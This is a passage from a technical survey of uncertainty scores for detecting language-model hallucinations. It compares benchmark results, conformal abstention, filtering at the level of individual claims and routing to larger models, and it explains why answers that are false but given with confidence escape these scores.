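The order is the same for summaries. Llama lost the most quality from random sampling and had the largest gap between the two scores. Falcon lost the least, and its two scores tied. Three models are too few to confirm this pattern. But chat models usually concentrate their probability on fewer answers, so consistency scores may well do better on them than in these tests.

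*Semantic density* rates an answer by how many of the samples, weighted by probability, are close to it in meaning. Its results differ sharply even between two sets of short factual questions. With GPT-4o as judge, it reached a PRR of 0.65 to 0.75 on TriviaQA for the three models. That was narrowly the best result for Llama and Mistral, though CoCoA did better for Falcon. Someone who tested only on TriviaQA might well have chosen semantic density, even though its PRR on CoQA never exceeded 0.08.

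### AUROC and PRR can disagree

The choice of evaluation measure can also reverse which of two scores comes out ahead. Suppose a model gives ten answers, three of them wrong. Score A ranks two of the wrong answers as the most doubtful but the third as the least doubtful. Score B ranks two right answers as the most doubtful, followed by all three wrong ones.

| | AUROC | PRR over the first half of rejections |
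|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Score B | 0.71 | 0.19 |

AUROC gives every pair of answers the same weight, so the one error that A ranks badly lowers its AUROC a lot. The PRR over the first half depends on which answers a filter would remove first. A is the better choice for someone who can check only two of the ten answers, because they would find two errors with A and none with B.

Vashurin and colleagues rely on this half-range PRR, while Agnimo and colleagues compare scores mainly by AUROC and compute the PRR over all rejections. Neither figure can be converted into the other. PRR can use a continuous quality rating, which suits translations and summaries, whereas AUROC needs a cut-off between good and bad.

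### What the large comparisons found

| Comparison | Models | Tasks | Measure | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Six chat and instruction-tuned models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | One-sentence answers to five question sets | AUROC | Semantic entropy |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Three base models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Questions, translation, summaries | PRR, first half | CoCoA |
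| Ou and colleagues | Five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families | Trivia, maths, programming | Seven measures of ranking, calibration and coverage | Degree and eigenvalue scores |
| Agnimo and colleagues | Three instruction-tuned models, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Short and long factual answers, faithfulness to a document, invented entities | Mainly AUROC | No single winner; claim-conditioned probability and CoCoA most consistent |

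The first two results conflict less than they seem to, because Farquhar and colleagues left perplexity and the degree score out of their main experiment. Vashurin and colleagues tested both alongside semantic entropy, and the degree score beat semantic entropy on TriviaQA by at least 0.07 for all three models.

That agrees with Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), who tested 21 scores in *The Origins of Stochasticity* and found the degree and eigenvalue scores best overall. They had models answer both directly and after a chain of thought, and they report that how well the scores worked depended on the task and on which way the model answered. "Best overall" covers calibration and coverage as well as ranking, so these two scores may not rank answers best on every task. The choice of tasks also matters, because the three test sets contain no translation or summarisation, where the degree score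 did badly for Llama 3.1.

Ou and colleagues also found that, among the models whose internals they could access, larger ones had lower uncertainty on every score tested. Some drop is expected, since larger models usually know more. With lower uncertainty overall, a threshold chosen for a small model will probably flag too few answers from a large one. The finding does not show whether the scores are any worse at ranking a large model's answers.

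Agnimo and colleagues tested how well a ranking of scores holds up when the task or model changes. They ranked 46 scores in each of twelve combinations of four tasks and three models, then compared the rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of pairs of scores that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

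When the model stayed the same and the task changed, tau averaged 0.09 to 0.13. At 0.10, if there are no ties, 55% of pairs keep their order and 45% reverse it, so the ranking on one task barely helps predict the ranking on another. When the task stayed the same and the model changed, tau was 0.66 for short factual answers, 0.71 for long ones, 0.34 for faithfulness to a document and 0.30 for invented entities. At least for factual questions, a published test on the right task but the wrong model is therefore more useful than one on the right model but the wrong task.

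Differences in software can't account for much of the disagreement between Agnimo and colleagues and Vashurin and colleagues, because both groups used LM-Polygraph, which generates the answers, samples, probabilities and similarities once and computes every score from them. Agnimo and colleagues point out that such a library makes results comparable, but how meaningful the results are still depends on how well the answers were marked.

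Random variation may account for some of the smaller gaps. According to Fadeeva and colleagues, sampling makes consistency scores vary considerably between runs on short questions. Vashurin and colleagues published no error bars, because repeating their experiments would have taken too much computation. They argue that consistent results across three models and seven datasets make up for this. That argument reasonably supports CoCoA's overall lead, but not a difference as small as 0.409 against 0.406 on one model.

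Agnimo and colleagues also found that CoCoA, like claim-conditioned probability, ranks answers much as sequence probability does. Eccentricity, which needs only text, correlated weakly with all three. It may detect different errors, but Agnimo and colleagues did not test whether adding it to another score would catch more errors.

### Faithfulness to a document

Many products ask the model to answer from a supplied document, so what matters is whether the document supports the answer. Agnimo and colleagues used RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and descriptions of data in which human annotators marked every passage that the source contradicts or fails to support. A response with one marked passage counts as a hallucination, even if the passage is true.

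Most scores did poorly here. Averages over families of related scores were close to chance, whereas all six families beat chance on short factual questions. A plausible reason is that a model may assign high probability to a fact it learned in training, and repeat it across samples, even though the document doesn't mention it. Annotators still mark the statement as unsupported.

Sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability and CoCoA were among the best scores for Mistral 7B, but not for the two Llama 2 models. For Llama 2 13B, the number of tokens in the response predicted hallucination best, with an AUROC of 0.75. AttentionScore, which is computed from attention weights (how much each token draws on the others), came next at 0.69. A text-only version of P(True) reached 0.67.

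Length predicts hallucination here partly because a response is labelled a hallucination if it contains even one unsupported statement, and each extra sentence is another chance to make one. If every sentence carried a 10% risk, 27% of three-sentence responses and 85% of eighteen-sentence responses would contain at least one unsupported statement. Agnimo and colleagues found the same rates for Llama 2 13B in the shortest and longest fifths of its responses, although they did not measure the risk per sentence.

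Within each fifth of the responses by length, length itself was almost useless for detecting errors, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability still reached 0.64 to 0.75 in all five groups for Mistral, so length alone didn't explain their results for that model. For both Llama models, they were near or below chance. AttentionScore rose from 0.50 among the shortest Llama 2 13B responses to 0.77 among the longest. Across all the tasks, its ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with length. Agnimo and colleagues think this may be because it adds up contributions from every token.

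A filter based on length would do well in this test by withholding long responses, many of which are mostly correct. It would not show which sentence the document fails to support. The experiment scored whole responses, so it did not test whether uncertainty scores could find the faulty passage. Someone could test this using RAGTruth's annotations.

Annotators also distinguished statements that contradict the source from those that add information not found in it. The scores ranked similarly on both kinds of hallucination, and the best ones did better when a response contained both.

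Perplexity did better on XSum, reaching a PRR of 0.369 for Llama 3.1. Quality there was also measured as agreement with the source, but the ratings came from AlignScore rather than from people, the summaries were short, and the models were base models. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

### Questions about things that don't exist

HalluLens includes a test that asks models about invented names, such as animal species or companies that don't exist. An answer counts as correct if the model rejects the premise and as an error if the model accepts it.

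Agnimo and colleagues found that the scores based on contradictions between samples, which do well on factual answers, did less well on invented names. A model that invents a description has no fact to rely on, so it should invent a different one each time. One possible reason the scores still did less well is that these descriptions can differ without contradicting each other. For example, one answer might say that a fictional beetle lives in Peru and another that it eats bark, and an entailment model would find no contradiction. Another possible reason is that a model can accept the false premise in every sample.

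Claim-conditioned probability was competitive on this task, while AttentionScore varied between models. Agnimo and colleagues advise comparing AttentionScore with a simple token count before relying on it. The test measures only whether the model declined, so a high AUROC here wouldn't show that a score can locate an invented statement in an answer.

### Scores based on unusual activations

One family of scores ranked near the bottom almost everywhere. These scores take the model's internal activations for an answer, treat them as a point in a space with many dimensions, and measure how unusual that point is. *Mahalanobis distance* is the best known:

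distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the point for the new answer, μ is the average point in a reference set, and Σ describes how the reference points spread in each direction. Distance from the average counts for less in directions where the reference points vary widely. Fitting μ and Σ to the reference set doesn't require marking the examples right or wrong. Agnimo and colleagues used separate sets of 1,000 examples for scores that need such fitting.

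Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. A relative version, which also uses a background collection of text, did equally badly, and another variant, robust density estimation, was in the bottom five in 7. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a false answer needn't look unusual, because the model generates it in the same way as a true one. "The capital is Sydney" may produce activations much like those of "The capital is Canberra". They say the choice of layer, reference text and other settings could also affect the result. Probes use the same activations but learn from marked answers, so the poor results for these distances aren't evidence against probes.

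### Choosing a score by access and cost

| Score | Access needed | Extra computation | Best suited to | Weak on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | Token probabilities | Almost none | Multiple choice, translation, short summaries | Answers with many possible wordings |
| Claim-conditioned probability | The ten most probable tokens at each position | Entailment judgements on tokens | Short factual answers, invented entities | Faithfulness to a document, for some models |
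| Degree, eigenvalue and eccentricity scores | Text only | Several samples and pairwise comparisons | Short and long factual answers | Faithfulness to a document, invented entities |
| Semantic entropy | Text, or token probabilities as well | Several samples and entailment judgements | Decisions about a question as a whole | Summaries, multiple choice |
| CoCoA | Token probabilities | Several samples and similarity comparisons | Translation, or a mixture of tasks | No task by a wide margin in the tests on base models |
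| AttentionScore | Attention weights | Little | Possibly faithfulness to a document, if it beats length | Invented entities, for some models |

A consistency score is the realistic choice for a service that returns only text, and for factual questions it detects errors only slightly worse than scores that use token probabilities. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1, the degree score even beat CoCoA, which uses token probabilities as well as consistency. For translation and summaries, error detection suffers much more without the probabilities.

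Where probabilities are available, sequence probability is a sensible score to start with, and Agnimo and colleagues call it a strong baseline. Sampling is worth adding only if it detects clearly more errors on the task. On multiple choice with Llama 3.1, for example, CoCoA did slightly worse than sequence probability despite generating several extra answers. Any trial should also test the number of tokens as a score, and ideally include a few hundred answers marked by hand.

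A method that ranks well in published tests can still perform badly if the threshold is poorly chosen. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues tested nineteen methods under conditions closer to real use. Most were sensitive to the choice of threshold and vulnerable to prompts written to mislead them.

### Old and small models

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller and older than today's leading systems. Agnimo and colleagues used Llama 2 and an early Mistral model because people had already annotated those models' responses. Testing a newer model would require people to annotate its responses too. Researchers also tend to choose open-weight models because some scores need token probabilities or activations, and large open-weight models are expensive to run thousands of times.

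Ou and colleagues come closest to current practice because they test Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 and include reasoning before the answer. None of the four comparisons in the table covers a leading model released in 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on familiar trivia, and the mistakes that remain may be of a different kind. If more of them are errors the model repeats every time, consistency scores will catch a smaller share. If training has left the model's probabilities less closely tied to its accuracy, token-probability scores will also detect errors less well. Rankings of the scores agree poorly across tasks, so results from 2023 models may not hold for newer ones.

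## From a score to a more truthful answer

An uncertainty score makes a system more truthful only if the system's designers act on it. They can withhold the answer, show a different sample, delete the doubtful parts of a long answer, or pass the question to a search engine or a stronger model. All four can reduce the number of false answers that users see, but only showing a different sample or passing the question on can also increase the number of true ones.

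### Withholding doubtful answers

A *risk-coverage curve* describes a filter by plotting the error rate among the answers it shows against coverage, with one point for each threshold. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Its curve might include these points:

| Coverage | True answers shown | False answers shown | Error rate among answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 700 | 300 | 30% |
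| 80% | 620 | 180 | 22.5% |
| 60% | 500 | 100 | 16.7% |
| 40% | 360 | 40 | 10% |
| 20% | 190 | 10 | 5% |

At 40% coverage, users see 40 false answers instead of 300, but only 360 true answers instead of 700. A useless score would leave the error rate at 30% at any coverage, while a perfect one would reduce it to zero at 70% coverage. Even with a perfect score, users would see no more than the 700 true answers the model started with.

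Bouchard and Chauhan measured the effect on answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, using 1,000 questions from each of several sets. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the model was right 28% of the time. Keeping only answers with a confidence of at least 0.6 on the best consistency score raised this to 63%, but coverage fell to at most 44%, because the right answers that made up 63% of those kept can't have exceeded 28% of all questions. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, filtering by the best token-probability score raised accuracy from 70% to 85%, which implies a coverage of at most 82%.

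### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

A developer who wants a 10% error rate could pick the threshold that gives exactly 10% on a set of test questions. But that threshold fits the accidents of those particular questions, and the error rate on new ones may be higher. *Conformal* methods add a correction for this. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use the following procedure:

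1. Collect n questions with known answers, drawn in the same way as the questions users will ask. This is the *calibration set*.
2. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, α.
3. Have the model answer the calibration questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and compute its score.
4. Use the most permissive threshold that satisfies

(false answers shown + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 calibration questions and α at 10%, the filter can show at most 99 false answers. In the example above, coverage is then just under 60%.

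The extra 1 stands for the user's new question. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 questions. Nobody knows whether the model will answer it correctly, so the rule counts it as an error. The correction matters most for small calibration sets. With fewer than nine calibration questions, no threshold can satisfy a 10% target, even if the model makes no mistakes.

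The guarantee is that the probability of showing a false answer to a new question is at most α, averaged over the random choice of both the calibration set and the new question. Liu, Qiao and colleagues point out in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) that a withheld answer does not count as an error. The 10% is therefore a share of all questions asked, including those that get no answer. In the example, nearly 100 of the roughly 600 answers shown would be false, an error rate of about 17%.

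Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the procedure on Gemini Pro, scoring each displayed answer by how many sampled answers matched it. They report that the procedure reliably kept the error rate within the target. On a dataset with many long answers, it withheld significantly fewer answers than a filter based on sequence probability. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two were about equal.

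Users probably care more about the error rate among the answers they see. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes a rule that limits this rate with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It adds a safety margin to the error rate measured on the calibration set:

measured error rate among answers shown + √(log(2/δ) / 2m) ≤ α

Here m is the number of calibration answers shown, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. At 20% coverage in the example, the measured error rate is 5% and the margin for δ = 0.1 is 8.7 points, so the total of 13.7% exceeds a 10% target. This margin is wider than necessary when errors are rare. An exact calculation for answers marked right or wrong gives an upper limit of 7.6%, which meets the target. *COIN* (2025) also uses such upper limits to set thresholds for question answering.

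No calculation can rescue a model that is wrong too often. If its error rate is μ, any filter that brings the rate among displayed answers down to α must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the answers. For an error rate of 30% and a target of 10%, the minimum is 22%. The filter in the example has to withhold 60% because its score also ranks many true answers as doubtful. Kotte tested five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, whose average error rate was 44% on TriviaQA and 80% on NQ-Open. For a 10% target, even a perfect score would have to withhold 38% of the answers on the first set and 78% on the second.

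### Where the guarantee stops

A conformal guarantee applies to the average error rate across all questions, not to any single answer or kind of question. If half of the questions concern geography and half concern law, a system that shows false answers to 2% of the geography questions and 18% of the law questions meets a 10% target, but a lawyer using it for legal questions would see errors at nearly twice that rate.

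The guarantee also stops holding when the questions change. Kotte tested thresholds set on one dataset on another, in 16 cases where the model's error rate on the new data was above the target. The filter missed the target in 14 of them. A method that adjusts the threshold after each marked answer failed in the same 14 cases, although it helped when the data changed gradually.

Even on the same kind of question, the guarantee depends on how accurately the calibration answers are marked. Liu and colleagues studied models that turn a question into a database query. Such a query is usually marked by running it on a test database and comparing the result with that of a reference query. But two queries with different meanings can return the same table by chance, so some wrong queries are marked correct. Liu and colleagues used these marks to set a threshold for a 10% error rate, then had two database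 experts judge the answers without seeing the marks. By the experts' judgement, the system gave wrong answers to 20.0% of questions with one model and 17.2% with another. The conformal rule could not correct for the marking errors because it treats the marks as accurate.

### Choosing among samples

If a model has already produced several answers, the system can show the one with the most support among them. For short answers, this is the answer that appears most often (a plurality vote). For longer answers, the system compares every pair and shows the answer closest to the rest. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe a version that counts, for each answer, how many others the model rates as similar. It shows the answer with the highest count, or withholds it if that count is too low.

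Voting can replace a false answer with a true one, but only if the true answer is the most frequent. Suppose a model answers four questions ten times each:

| Question | Votes for the true answer | Votes for wrong answers | Chance that one random sample is right | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 and 2 | 50% | Right |
| 2 | 4 | 3 and 3 | 40% | Right |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 40% | Wrong |
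| 4 | 0 | 10 | 0% | Wrong |

Picking one of the ten samples at random would give 1.3 right answers on average, and voting gives 2. The true answer can win with less than half of the votes if the errors are scattered, as in the second question. In the third, the model gave the true answer just as often, but the errors all agree, so voting never selects it. With three questions like the third and one like the first, random picking would average 1.7 right answers and voting would give only 1.

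Drawing more samples makes a majority vote more likely to pick the answer the model gives most often. If there are only two possible answers and the model gives the true one 60% of the time, the vote is right 68% of the time with five samples and 85% with 25. If the model gives the true answer 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and 15%. When all the samples share an error, the number of samples makes no difference.

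Some mistakes in grouping don't change the result of the vote. Liu and colleagues tested systems that generated 50 queries for each question and answered with one from the largest group. The researchers grouped the queries by their results on one database, then regrouped them with a stricter test that used several. Both methods chose the same query for 97.1% of the answers. The stricter grouping lowered the error rate, but mainly by changing which questions the systems answered. Grouping mistakes evidently affected the size of the winning group, which served as the confidence score, more than the choice of winner.

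A selection method can beat one random sample without beating the answer the system would otherwise have shown. In the maths tests by Vashurin and colleagues, Falcon 3 did better by taking the most probable token at every step than by choosing among samples by their probability. Any test of a selection method should include that simpler alternative.

### Removing doubtful claims

If a system withholds a whole biography because of one doubtful date, the reader loses everything else in it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that removes only the doubtful claims. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote a response, split it into claims and counted how many of five further responses supported each one. The system deleted the claims with too little support, and GPT-4 merged the rest into a new text.

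They set the threshold with a conformal rule. For each calibration response, they found the lowest support threshold such that every remaining claim was true at that threshold and at all higher ones. They then sorted these values and chose one high enough to cover the required share of responses. With 50 responses and a target of 80%, they would choose the 41st lowest value. This guarantees that a new response of the same kind will contain no false claims with a probability of at least 80%, again averaged over calibration sets and questions. A response with every claim deleted counts as correct.

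Mohri and Hashimoto marked the claims in 50 biographies by hand. Only about 25% of the original biographies had no false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% but kept only around half of the claims. On 50 maths problems, deleting about 10% of the claims raised the share of error-free solutions by about 15 percentage points. These sets are small, so the percentages are rough.

Deleting claims from a single response can leave little information, since it doesn't add any true claims. One biography of a Romanian historian originally described his party, his political campaigns and his field of study. After filtering, it described him only as a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia who was born in 1848 and died in 1933.

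Pooling claims from several responses can. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, take five responses, extract their claims and merge duplicates. They then draw a network in which each claim has a link to every response that supports it. A claim's number of links is its ordinary support count. They instead use *closeness*, the inverse of the claim's average distance from everything else in the network:

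closeness = (number of responses and claims − 1) / (sum of the shortest distances to all the others)

Suppose three responses all support claim A, and the first two also support claim B. Claim C appears only in the first response and claim D only in the third, so counting supporting responses ranks C and D equally. But C's distances to the six other points add up to 15 and D's to 17, which gives closeness scores of 0.40 and 0.35. C ranks higher because it appears in a response that has more in common with the others.

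When GPT-4 gave ten responses about each person, closeness separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.855, compared with 0.839 for the support count. The gain was larger for GPT-3.5, from 0.852 to 0.898. The system then drops the claims with low closeness and has the model write a paragraph from the rest. On biographies of 180 people by GPT-3.5, Jiang and colleagues report that their method improved factuality, the share of claims that were true, by 2–4% over existing methods. When they set the thresholds so that 95% of the claims were true, it produced 70% more true claims than the best alternative. GPT-4 Turbo judged the claims using Wikipedia, and its errors could affect a gain as small as 2–4%.

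Pooling claims from several responses helps most when the reader wants a detailed answer. With the ordinary support count, pooling gave a better balance of truth and detail at higher claim counts, but filtering a single response reached a higher peak in factuality. The extra responses add more true claims to choose from, but also more made-up ones.

Removing claims one by one works badly when the claims depend on each other. If a filter deletes the second step of a proof, the third may no longer follow, even if it is true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids deletion by sampling complete answers from the part of the model's distribution where claims score well. It reports that this gives more useful answers than deletion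 does at the same level of factuality, especially when the claims are closely connected.

### Passing doubtful questions on

A system can also pass questions with high uncertainty scores to a larger model. In the example at the start of this section, the original model got 200 of the 400 most doubtful questions right. If a larger model answers those 400 and gets 300 right, the total rises from 700 true answers to 800, with 200 false ones. Withholding answers to the 400 would leave 500 true answers and 100 false ones. If the larger model got fewer than 200 of the 400 right, passing them on would reduce the number of true answers below 700.

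Mudgal tested this with small models that fit on a laptop. The small model answers each question five times, and the system computes the entropy of the answers. If the entropy is above a threshold, the system sends the question to a larger model. Otherwise, it shows the most frequent answer. In the earlier example, the five samples were D, A, B, D and C, and the right answer was B. The most frequent answer was D, but the samples disagreed enough that the system sent the question to a larger model, which answered B.

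The largest gain came from pairing SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) with Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion). Accuracy rose from 15% to 65% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but fell from 70% to 50% on WinoGrande, a set of two-choice questions. The average gain over five question sets was 26 percentage points, compared with 3 points when the same small model passed its questions to a larger SmolLM2. The gain seems to depend heavily on how good the larger model is.

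These results are too noisy for precise estimates. The question sets were small, and SmolLM2's own score on WinoGrande was 70% in one pairing and 40% in the other, although the larger model doesn't affect that score. Mudgal also didn't include a comparison with sending every question to the larger model. Passing on only the doubtful questions typically took about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for one answer from the small model. Five samples plus an occasional call to a larger model may take more compute than using the larger model from the start.

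Instead of using a larger model, the system can search for documents, add them to the prompt and have the model answer again. The model can then give a true answer that it couldn't have given from memory, provided the documents contain it and the model uses them correctly. But the original score doesn't apply to the new answer, and many scores are poor at detecting statements that a document doesn't support. A system that searches when the score shows high uncertainty therefore needs a separate check on the new answer.

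A model gets neither kind of help if its answers show no uncertainty. Gemma 3 1B gave consistent answers on all five of Mudgal's question sets, even when they were wrong. Its entropy stayed near zero, so the system didn't pass its questions to the larger model.

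## False answers given with confidence

Suppose the model in the Australia example has learned the wrong capital. It gives the string "Sydney" a probability of 0.97, and all five samples are "Sydney". Sequence probability gives an uncertainty of 0.03 nats. All the samples mean the same thing, so the degree score, semantic entropy and CoCoA are all 0. A filter based on any of these scores would show the false answer.

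### The argument from the answer distribution

The same failure follows for every score of this type from a short argument:

1. Token-probability, consistency and combined scores depend only on the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, or on samples drawn from them.
2. The same probabilities can accompany a true answer or a false one.
3. A score computed only from those probabilities is therefore the same in both cases, so it can't separate them.

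The first premise holds even though many of these methods also use an entailment or similarity model, because that model only compares the meanings of two texts. It can match "Sydney" with "It is Sydney", but it doesn't check whether Sydney is the capital.

To illustrate the second premise, suppose the model also gives "Wellington" a probability of 0.97 as the capital of New Zealand. This answer has the same scores as "Sydney", but it is true. The premise also holds for a single question. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney tomorrow, the model's answer would become true, but its probabilities would stay the same.

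The argument rules out a perfect score, but a score can still be useful if most errors come with a wide spread of answers. Suppose a model gives 800 true answers and 200 false ones, and that 80% of the true answers and a quarter of the false ones (50) have an uncertainty of exactly 0. Even if the score ranks all the other answers perfectly, its AUROC can't exceed 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.85. The best filter would show all 800 true answers along with 50 false ones, an error rate of 5.9%. Any stricter threshold would remove true answers and leave the same 50 false ones, which can't be seen from the AUROC alone.

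The argument also doesn't cover information that the probabilities leave out. Before computing probabilities, a model gives every token a number called a *logit*. Each token's probability is the exponential of its logit, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. With two candidate tokens, logits of 10 and 6.5 give probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, and so do logits of 20 and 16.5. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that averages the negative logits of the tokens in a group of matching answers, on the theory that larger logits indicate better training on the subject.

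Ma and colleagues tested their logit-based score on questions for which every sample had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is always 0 on such questions, so its AUROC is 0.5. Their score reached 0.59 to 0.67 across two models and two question sets. This signal is weak and may not come from the size of the logits. If a model gives an answer with a probability of 0.8, five samples will all match it 33% of the time by chance. Sequence probability would also differ between that answer and one with a probability of 0.97, but they compared their score only with semantic entropy.

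### Detectors that learn only from true statements

A detector that learns what is true from a collection of facts, rather than using the model's probabilities, usually can't work without examples of errors. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove this in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*.

The mathematical setting has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. For any world on the list, the detector can check whether a statement is true there, but it isn't told which world is real. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, and each of them appears eventually. After each one, the detector can also check which statements the language model can produce, and it then guesses whether the model ever produces a false one. The detector succeeds if, from some step onward, all its guesses are right.

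Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector given true statements can succeed exactly when some method could identify the real world from those statements. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 when such identification is possible, and very few collections of possible worlds meet her condition.

A simple example shows how detection fails. Number the statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world 1 only the first statement is true, in world 2 only the first two are, and so on, but in one further world every statement is true. The language model can produce all the statements, so it makes errors in every world except the last. Now suppose someone shows the detector statement 1 again and again. These examples are consistent with world 1, so a successful detector must eventually report that the model makes errors. The person then repeats statement 2 until the detector reports errors again, then statement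 3, and so on forever. Every statement eventually appears, so the actual world is the one in which all of them are true and the model makes no errors, but the detector has wrongly reported errors infinitely often.

The paper's example of an impossible case is mistaken, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. The worlds in that example are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. A detector could identify the right one by taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. This gives the correct answer once the smallest number has appeared.

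Detection becomes possible for any such list of worlds if every statement eventually appears with a label of true or false. The detector checks whether the language model can produce any statement labelled false. Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training detectors on errors that experts have marked. But this detector catches only statements that somebody has already marked, so the proof doesn't show that it could recognise a new error.

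Neither theorem applies directly to uncertainty scores. Both concern whether a model makes any errors at all, rather than whether a particular answer is false, and both leave out prompts. They also treat the model as a set of possible outputs, ignoring the probabilities that uncertainty scores use. Moreover, a practical filter can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. The theorems do suggest that adding more true statements to a detector's training data may not make up for a lack of examples labeled as errors.

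### Misconceptions learned from the training text

A model can become confident in a falsehood by learning its training text well. If nine out of ten passages about a question repeat the same myth, a model whose probabilities match the text will give the myth a probability of about 90%. Its confidence is well calibrated to what people write but not to what is true. A model can also be confident in an outdated answer that was correct when the developers collected the text.

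TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare uncertainty scores with probes trained on answers marked correct or incorrect. The table gives the AUROC for the four models tested with both methods.

| Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Probe |
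|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The probes reached 0.80 to 0.97 across the study's eleven models, which have up to 14 billion parameters. The gap is specific to questions about misconceptions. On three sets of science, common-sense and fact-checking questions, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2 7B, and a method based on the model's activations reached 0.91 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues conclude that on misconceptions the model's outputs reflect what it believes, whether or not that is correct.

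The figures for semantic entropy probably exaggerate the problem. Cho and colleagues gave each model a question with a correct or an incorrect answer, rather than using answers the model had written, and tested whether scores could separate the two. Semantic entropy is usually computed once per question, so if they did so here, both answers got the same value. With one answer of each kind per question, the AUROC would then be 0.5 even if the model had no misconceptions. P(True) is computed separately for each answer, which makes it the fairer comparison, and it also did badly.

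The activations contain a signal that the answer probabilities lack, but a probe trained on one set of questions may not detect it in another. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe only on TruthfulQA and applied it to the other three sets, its average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also give a confident false answer to a question that it usually gets right. Two studies from the same research group set out to find such cases: Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, and Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*. Both use factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and both follow the same procedure:

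1. Ask the question plainly, after three worked examples. Take one answer by choosing the most probable token each time, and sample five more at temperature 0.5. If all six match the reference answer exactly, the model counts as knowing it.
2. Ask again with different text around the question, and keep the cases where the model now gets it wrong.
3. Measure how certain the model was of the wrong answer. The measures are the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy.
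4. Set a threshold for each measure where it best separates wrong answers from right ones, using equal numbers of both. Wrong answers on the certain side of the threshold count as certain errors.

Adding text to a prompt can make a model wrongly answer a question it otherwise gets right, even if the text isn't misleading. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* used a request written as if by a child with a school project, and a story with deliberate spelling mistakes about two students who only need to pass a test. *HACK* added ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Depending on the model and the prompt, models gave wrong answers to 4–6% of the TriviaQA questions and 7–14% of the Natural Questions questions whose answers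 they knew.

*HACK* also tested whether "knowing" meant more than passing the first step, by adding a vector to the model's activations that should move it towards true answers. This can help only if the model has stored the right answer. On TriviaQA, the vector corrected 13–21% of errors on known questions, but only 5–7% of errors on questions where all six original answers had been wrong.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were certain. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* had found a similar range, 10–40%. The table gives the average shares from *HACK* for Mistral 7B and for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

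| Measure of certainty | Questions | Mistral | Mistral, tuned | Gemma, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% | 24.8% |
| First-token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | TriviaQA | 18.1% | 21.8% | 22.9% |
| Gap between top two tokens | Natural Questions | 42.1% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.7% |
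| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% | 24.0% |

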